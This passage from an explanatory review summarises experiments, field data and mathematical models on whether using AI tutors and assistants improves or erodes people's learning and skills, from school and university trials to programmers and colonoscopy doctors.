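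The Middlebury experiment also had features that partly served as guardrails. Students had to stay for at least 50 minutes, even if they stopped studying early, and proctors watched them. They knew that a test was coming and earned lottery tickets for correct answers. They were also strong students, with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600. A pupil doing homework alone has none of this supervision and can use the AI to finish sooner.

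The tasks differed too. The Turkish pupils were practising a procedure, and asking for the answer let them skip the practice. The Middlebury students were learning facts and ideas, and ChatGPT's explanations gave them more of the material on the test. No one has shown that unrestricted ChatGPT would help the Middlebury students learn to solve equations.

Other experiments tend to support the Middlebury result. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised experiments that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This agrees with Deming's count of studies, which were mostly positive, and is higher than the average of about zero that Maier and Gunzenhäuser found for programming exams without AI. But some of the largest gains come from trials with fewer than 200 medical or dental students, and publication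 bias may have inflated them.

### Lessons with someone in charge

An AI tutor can also compare well with good teaching. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a carefully designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, according to Oreopoulos and Low's summary in *One Click Away* (2026). The website Live in the Future reports an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 SD among 194 students, who finished the AI lesson in 49 minutes instead of 60. Students took the test immediately after the lesson, so, as with the guided group in the joystick experiment, the large gain doesn't show how much they would retain.

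Google tested its teaching model, LearnLM, with Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British schools use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform randomly gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a person wrote every message, and in others a person checked messages drafted by LearnLM before sending them. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports that the people checking LearnLM's drafts approved 76% of them with little or no editing. On later, harder topics, pupils succeeded 66% of the time after chats with supervised AI, 61% after chats with a person alone and 56% after hints. In a trial this small, the gap between the AI and the human tutors could easily be chance.

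The largest gain from ordinary school lessons over several weeks comes from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). For eight weeks, teachers in a random half of the classes used Gemini, Google's AI, in about half of their lessons. They used its Guided Learning feature, which mostly responds with questions.

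In each lesson, the teacher introduced the aims, pairs of students worked through the material with Gemini on a shared device, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. Students rarely just asked for answers (5% of conversations), and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for.

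Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a final test than students in the comparison classes (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google has an interest in the result, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The researchers registered their plan in advance and gave the teachers in both groups the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the gain.

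The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI itself, because the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, pair work and a new lesson structure, while the other classes had ordinary lessons. Google and Fab AI say that the teachers were as essential as the technology. The trial also doesn't show how long the gain lasted, because lessons ended on 5 December 2025 and data collection finished on 10 December, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

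### A tutor that few students used

Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low ran a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily extra-help sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent those sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website whose AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers. Students in the other grades had their usual sessions, which in most schools included practice software without a chatbot.

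The Khan Academy students gained about 0.06 SD more in a school year. For those who took part for the whole second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD. But little of this seems to have come from the AI, because the estimated gain per hour of practice, about 0.007 SD, is within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 that an earlier study found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

Khanmigo probably added little because students didn't use it much and seldom used it to reason through the maths. In the second year, 96% of students tried it, but the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Students mostly sent brief answers to its questions or clicked on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made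 the tutor open automatically, but students used it no more than before. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that it works well for keen students but that "most students don't use it that way".

Guardrails are not enough if students don't use the tutor. A later experiment in the same district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues), built the AI into the practice itself. It randomly gave more than 6,000 middle-school students practice software with or without AI help. Students with AI worked more slowly and tried fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had AI help and also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, but their gains were only marginally significant and concentrated in one of the exercises they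 had practised.

### A tutor that came with lower grades

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI tutor on 2,379 undergraduates before offering it to all 40,000 students. Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses. The tutor used GPT-4o and drew on materials that the instructors chose. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act more like a tutor.

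Students whose instructors had the tutor finished with lower grades, by 0.37 SD between sections of the same course and 0.29 SD across all the courses, though the second estimate was only marginally significant. Their recorded participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, quizzes and assignments, was also 0.90 SD lower between sections of the same course. They were active there on fewer days and viewed fewer pages. Some of this may be harmless, since a student can ask the tutor when an essay is due instead of looking it up, but skipping quizzes and assignments is a bigger problem.

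Practice scores improved in the Turkish trial, but homework scores at Maryland either did not improve or were lower, even though students could use the tutor for homework. The tutor does not seem to have improved any part of their coursework.

Final grades are also an imperfect measure of what students can do unaided. They may include homework and participation, so students who submitted less could get lower grades even if they knew as much. Instructors grade differently, and with 15 instructors in each group, a few strict ones could change the result. Students in the other sections could presumably use ordinary chatbots, so the trial probably measured the effect of adding an official tutor rather than of having AI.

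Of students' requests, 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they now asked their instructor fewer questions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university as among other students. Jing Liu and colleagues found only limited evidence of other differences between groups, so this difference needs confirming.

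*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the Maryland trial with another of Jing Liu's studies, released the same month. In the second study, teachers in Arizona assigned problems to 6,000 middle-school students on a website called Goblins, where an AI tutor could talk to them through a cartoon of their own teacher. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who did less. Nobody assigned the amount of practice at random, so the students who did more may simply have been keener on mathematics. About half the students reached two problems a week, apparently a higher rate of use than Khanmigo's.

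### Learning on the job

Workers can also learn from AI, and outages can help test whether they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant sometimes stopped working. Contractor and Reyes describe the study's evidence as consistent with learning. Agents don't choose when an outage happens, so they can't prepare for it or avoid it. But they also improve with ordinary experience, so the fairest comparison is with equally experienced agents who never had the assistant. An outage tests what people can do in their first hours without AI, not what they could still do months later.

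Other evidence from work is mixed. In the Trio trial, programmers learned less with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. This suggests that people may need some expertise before they can learn from AI's drafts. However, less educated adults in the Argentine experiment kept some of their gain, which is evidence against this.

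### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Who guided the use of AI | What it replaced | Amount of use | Result and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Pupils | Working out practice problems | Four sessions | −0.19 SD, same session |
| Middlebury | Students | Some drafting, with average study time unchanged | One session | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD a week later |
| Harvard physics | The tutor's designers | A well-taught class | One lesson | About twice the learning, at once |
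| Sierra Leone | Teachers | Half of ordinary mathematics lessons | About 15 hours | +0.26 SD, within days |
| Tennessee | Pupils, with a tutor that withheld answers | Other remedial practice | About 30 minutes' practice a week, little of it with the tutor | +0.06 SD a year, end-of-term tests |
| Maryland | Instructors set it up, students chose when to use it | Some course activity | Optional, for a semester | −0.37 SD, final grades |

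Guidance helps explain some of these results. In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the lessons, and students used the AI a lot and gained. In a Nigerian trial that Contractor and Reyes include in their average, secondary-school students practised English with AI in teacher-guided after-school sessions and gained about 0.24 SD. But the Middlebury students gained without guidance, and the Maryland students got lower grades even though their instructors could adjust the tutor.

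What the AI replaced explains more of the difference in results. At Middlebury, students with AI studied for about as long on average as students without it, and spent more of that time reading and searching. At Maryland, students with the tutor did less on the course website. In the Chinese study that Riley relies on, according to Contractor and Reyes, the exam losses fell mostly on the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored just as well. Barcaui's ChatGPT users, who remembered less after 45 days, had also studied for less time. In these last two studies, however, people chose how long to work, and the keener ones probably spent longer.

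Time can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish pupils had fixed sessions and still did worse after using the chatbot for answers. AI seems most likely to leave people more able when it doesn't shorten their study and they spend that time on what they are meant to learn, and neither condition is enough alone.

These trials also compared AI with different alternatives. The Harvard tutor was compared with an excellent class, Khanmigo with other software, and ChatGPT at Middlebury with Google and Wikipedia. The same tutor could look very effective in one comparison and useless in another. None of the trials where AI clearly helped tested people more than about a week after they had finished using it.

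### What the theory predicts

Yan and Gašević's theory fits the contrast between students who asked AI for explanations and students who had it write for them. It also fits the Tennessee results in a limited way, because students who barely used the tutor could gain or lose little from it.

The theory has more trouble explaining the Maryland result. Students there mostly asked for information, explanations or solutions, and students at Middlebury mostly asked for explanations, yet the Maryland students did worse and the Middlebury students did better. The Maryland loss seems to come from quizzes and assignments that students skipped. A student could question the tutor, check its answers and rebuild them in her own words, and still learn less over the semester because she had stopped doing her other coursework. To predict that result, the theory would have to account for the learning that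 AI displaces, as Contractor and Reyes do when they separate how much people learn per hour from how many hours they study.

Verification does not account for the gains either. The British pupils did not need to check LearnLM's messages, because a person had already checked them. In Sierra Leone, probably few students could judge Gemini's mathematics, since they were using it to learn that mathematics. Both groups' test scores suggest that people can learn from AI without checking it, at least when it is usually right or someone else catches its mistakes. That is a problem for a definition of learning that requires verification. The prediction that checking improves learning could still be true, because none of these trials compared a group told to check the AI's work with a group told to accept it.

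Reconstruction fits better, though the evidence is indirect. Students in Sierra Leone discussed what they had learned, and students at Middlebury wrote about it. In Hamilton County, students in the condition that looked most promising had to get three answers in a row right. But the Middlebury students without AI also wrote essays, so writing alone can't explain why those with AI did better.

One experiment counts against the rule that people should always work alone before using AI. In Contractor and Reyes's study in Berlin, 334 university students read economics textbook passages with an AI tutor throughout, with the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone, or with no tutor. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than those with no tutor. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher than those with no tutor, a difference that could easily be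 due to chance. The study doesn't show that waiting did harm, but it provides no evidence that waiting helped.

The theory's expectation that people will benefit unequally has better support. In Sierra Leone, students gained about 0.2 SD more from Gemini for each SD they were ahead at the start. A student one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD, if that trend holds across the whole range. The July version of the Middlebury paper also reported larger gains among students with better grades. In Tennessee, where every student in the trial was already behind, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences of this kind. Stronger students may ask better questions or know enough to make sense of the answers. In either case, an AI tutor could raise a class's average while leaving its weakest students further behind.

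## What happens to skill after months or years of use?

Riva and colleagues, who finished searching the literature in October 2026, found that research on AI and human ability mostly measures individuals over minutes to weeks. We can't estimate the effects of longer use by multiplying those results. A school year of sessions like those in Liu's second fractions experiment would not lower people's scores by another 6 points each day, but missed practice on one topic could make the next topic harder. People also change how much they rely on AI after seeing how well it performs, which takes more than one session.

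A recent article that Riva and colleagues cite uses "never-skilling" to mean never learning a skill and "deskilling" to mean losing one. An hour is long enough to observe a beginner failing to learn something, but too short for an expert's skill to fade.

### Word problems and graph problems

The largest long-run record comes from ALEKS, the mathematics platform where older students began to spend less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of its data in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. ChatGPT reached everyone at once, so with no group of students without access, they compared word problems with graph problems, which students solve by moving parts of a plot on the screen. A change in the platform or the students should affect both kinds, so if only word problems changed after ChatGPT's release, AI is a likely cause.

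Over the next eleven quarters, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change in grade 5, where children probably have less freedom to use chatbots.

Rismanchian and colleagues then checked whether students had simply become quicker at word problems. On a college placement test, unsupervised students also sped up by 12% on word problems, but supervised students did not.

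On supervised tests, the odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. This estimate comes from questions that the placement test assigned at random. A student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would have a chance of about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance to about 74%.

The rise in unsupervised scores is good evidence that students used AI during those tests. Rismanchian and colleagues also think it rules out explanations of the fall in supervised scores that don't involve AI, since a change in the curriculum or in who took the test should lower both sets of scores. But the rise and the fall could have different causes. If later students read less well, perhaps because they had missed school during the pandemic, they would do worse on supervised word problems, and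 using AI would hide that weakness on the unsupervised tests.

The estimate of lost learning is also much less precise than a reader might expect from 3.2 million interactions. It rests on 6,698 answers, and the fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The data on study time and the data on test scores came from different students, and nobody observed whether any of them used AI. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

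The data cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but they don't follow individual students for that long. They compare each quarter's students with earlier ones, so they are evidence of never-skilling. The gap probably widened because more students took up AI, and the widening doesn't show that the harm to each student grew.

### Programmers in contests with and without AI

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) used records from 2018 to 2025 to follow 10,419 individual users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Nothing stops users from running AI there. Some of those followed also reached the finals of two in-person competitions that forbid AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

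Codeforces doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into a score called the "AI-prompt signature".

Among users who had not reached either competition, those with a signature one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, compared with an average gain of about 300. Ratings work roughly as they do in chess, where a player with an 18-point lead has about a 53% chance of winning. The shortfall was close to zero among people who had joined before 2019 and largest among those who joined after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021. Users who had reached the competitions showed no detectable shortfall.

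At the ICPC finals, the pattern reversed among people who had started in the AI era. Those whose practice had shifted more towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more per SD of shift, compared with an average of 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice, while others use it to practise more effectively. The qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, remove most of the first group, so among those who remain, more AI use goes with more skill.

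AI has helped people practise before. In research that Yao cites, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose the moves.

Both of Yao's main results are fragile. The ICPC result involves only 67 people from the AI era, and it stops being statistically significant when he includes people who practised less. When he includes less active Codeforces users, even those who reached the competitions show a shortfall.

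The signature may also reflect something other than AI. Practice habits did not change abruptly when Copilot or ChatGPT came out. The difference between newer and older users was largest on harder problems, where AI was least likely to supply a correct first attempt. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise could produce the same pattern.

Even if the signature does measure AI use, the results show only slower improvement. They don't show that programmers lost skills, because ratings rose on average in both groups.

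### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The system, which was not generative AI, marked suspected polyps on the video during the examination. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors did without it.

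The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on the days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could have affected the result. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. Workload could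 be one, since the centres' figures include 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI, and the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. But a Norwegian trial published that June, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had already tested for it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

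| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group showed a detectable gain or loss of skill once the AI was removed. The study had too few doctors to rule out a modest change in either direction.

Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may wear off once they stop using it entirely. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change, which suggests the doctors mainly missed smaller growths. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps.

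A three-year study by Okumura and others found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and that the doctors who were best at it kept improving. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

### What chat logs leave out

ALEKS and Codeforces provide some evidence about skill because they include tests or ratings. General-purpose chatbots have far more users but no such measure. Their logs mostly record skilled people using their existing stock of expertise, not whether anyone is forming new skills. Aysa Fan calls this the stock–formation gap.

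Suppose an accountant and a trainee each ask a chatbot to reconcile the same accounts. The logs would contain two similar requests and two finished tables, but they wouldn't show that the accountant could have done the work alone, or whether the trainee will ever be able to. To find out, researchers would have to test both people without AI before and after a period of use.

Experiments do measure ability in this way, but Fan notes that they have at most about a thousand participants. Fan found no study of general-purpose chatbots that linked people's logs to their own later unaided tests on any meaningful scale. We therefore can't tell from the logs whether AI is eroding skill, even when they show rising output. This gap matters most for newcomers. When earlier technologies replaced workers, societies adapted largely because the next generation learned different skills, and current data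 can't show whether that is happening now.

### A model of skill and reliance

Field data from chatbots cover only a few years, so researchers also use mathematical models to study what might happen later. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, extend the idea behind their one-off model of delegation and checking to a person who repeatedly does similar tasks. The person's skill, θ (theta), and the share of tasks they give to the AI, p, both change over time. Skill runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

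dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The left-hand sides are the rates at which skill and delegation change. In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning, which comes from the tasks people do themselves and is faster when they have less skill. Δpθ is forgetting, which increases with delegation, and Δ (delta) sets its speed. In the second equation, θₐ is the AI's skill, and the squared terms are the average errors of the person and the AI. Delegation rises when the AI's errors are smaller than the person's and falls when they are larger, and κ (kappa) sets how fast it adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

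With the paper's default settings (θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2), a person who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks gains skill at first, because the learning term (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) is larger than the forgetting term (2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24). But the AI's error (0.25) is smaller than the person's (0.36), so delegation grows too, and forgetting soon overtakes learning. The table compares this person with someone who starts by delegating 20% of tasks and someone who never uses AI.

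| Time | Skill, no AI | Skill, 20% at start | Share delegated | Skill, 30% at start | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.11 | Over 99% |

The person who starts by delegating 20% catches up with the AI at about time 2, finds that working alone now gives better results, and delegates less from then on. The person who starts at 30% never catches up. The model has two stable outcomes, perfect skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation, and a small difference at the start can determine which one a person reaches. A more capable AI is harder to overtake, which makes the second outcome more likely.

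For the person who starts at 30%, AI improves the work only briefly. Their average error starts at 0.33 with AI and 0.36 without it, but after about a quarter of a time unit, the person without AI does better. The model's time unit isn't tied to a real length of time, such as a week or a year.

These conclusions assume that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, while the AI's skill stays fixed below that level. Working without AI therefore always produces better work in the end, but real people may not fit these assumptions. If a person could never become as good as the AI, delegating everything would permanently produce better work, though the person would still lose the skill.

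The model also assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's answers. Huang and Vishnoi drop this assumption in another version, and the low-skill outcome is less bleak. If people learn from the answers three times as fast as they forget, and the AI's skill is 0.95, their skill settles at about 0.71 even if they delegate everything. People in the model also choose whatever works best now and never practise just to learn, as a student with an exam coming probably would.

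### The Augmentation Trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider someone who does plan ahead. Their decision-maker knows exactly how much skill AI use will cost and chooses how much to use it. Output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where S is the worker's skill and u is the share of work done with AI. α (alpha) is what AI adds whoever uses it, and β (beta) is how much more it adds for a skilled user. γ (gamma) makes each further use less valuable, because people hand over the easiest work first. Skill drifts towards (1 − u) times the worker's full potential, so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

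In an example using values from the paper, β and γ are 1, full potential is 1, and skill adjusts at 30% a year. The decision-maker values future output 10% less for each year of waiting. If α is 1, the best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises from 1 to about 1.11, but then skill declines. After about seven years output falls below 1, and it settles at about 0.98, lower than if the worker had never used AI.

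Using AI is still the better choice by the decision-maker's own standard, because the early gains count for more than the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this "steady-state loss". With these settings it occurs when α is between 0.75 and 1.25, and above that range AI raises output permanently. The loss comes from impatience, so the range disappears as the decision-maker's discount on the future shrinks to zero.

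The "trap" arises when the person who decides how much to use AI is not the one who bears the loss. Suppose a manager under pressure for quick results discounts the future by 50% a year. The manager's best choice is to use AI for 31% of the work, and output eventually settles at 0.90. To a worker who discounts at 10%, this path is worth about 9.8, compared with 10 for never using AI. The worker can also lose if the skill would be valuable in another job, because the employer has no reason to consider that value.

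When AI depends less on the user's expertise (β below 1), experienced workers can also reach their full potential while novices lose all their skill, much as in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

The results of Caosun and Aral's model depend on the assumption that work done with AI gives no practice. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists' judgement gradually declined after early gains from AI. But the Norwegian doctors kept examining patients themselves while the AI marked polyps, and showed no loss of skill afterwards. For work like theirs, the model probably overestimates the harm.

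### Children

In *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, Wei and Zhou (2026) model AI use by children, who still have most of their skills to learn. They make the familiar distinction between use that preserves a child's thinking and use that replaces it. When AI replaces it, the child loses some discipline now and some knowledge that later subjects build on. A child who skips fractions, for instance, will probably struggle with algebra.

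The model predicts greater harm at younger ages because it assumes that younger children's abilities are easier to shape and that they have more of the curriculum ahead of them. The ALEKS data show no change among the youngest pupils, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, which is about how much harm it does when AI replaces a child's thinking, not how often that happens.

Wei and Zhou also conclude that giving children AI can help where adults guide its use well and do harm where they don't, and that more capable AI requires better guidance. Their model treats adult guidance as fixed, so it can't show how parents or schools would respond if they noticed a problem.

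### Skills that people can let go

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that few people think literacy has made us worse thinkers, though Plato condemned writing as a form of offloading. It also cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills.

The calculator studies show that students can use a tool without losing a skill, but not that losing a skill is harmless. Rismanchian and colleagues also doubt that calculators are a good guide to chatbots, because a student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a chatbot can solve the whole problem.

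Caosun and Aral's model includes a case where letting a skill go is worthwhile. If α is 3 and the other settings stay the same, the best choice is to use AI for everything. The worker's skill falls to zero, but output settles at 2, twice what the worker could ever have produced alone. This works because the AI produces that much without needing the worker's skill and is always available.

Yao similarly argues that routine skill loss looks harmless only if AI is always available and reliable. People must also not need the skill for something else, such as checking the AI or learning the next subject. AI can become reliable enough for more tasks as it improves, but a pupil may still need fractions for algebra even if AI never gets a fraction wrong. Losing a skill is also less risky if people could quickly relearn it.

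The Polish doctors' skill may or may not meet these conditions. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points. If every clinic always used AI, a 6-point fall in unaided detection might never affect a patient. But a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas unaided might also do worse with AI, and would miss more of them on days when the AI is off.

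A profession as a whole may also need a skill that most of its members could do without. Riva and colleagues describe a formal model in which accurate AI recommendations reduce people's effort to learn so much that their shared general knowledge erodes. In this model, everyone can end up making worse decisions even if each person is right to rely on the AI.
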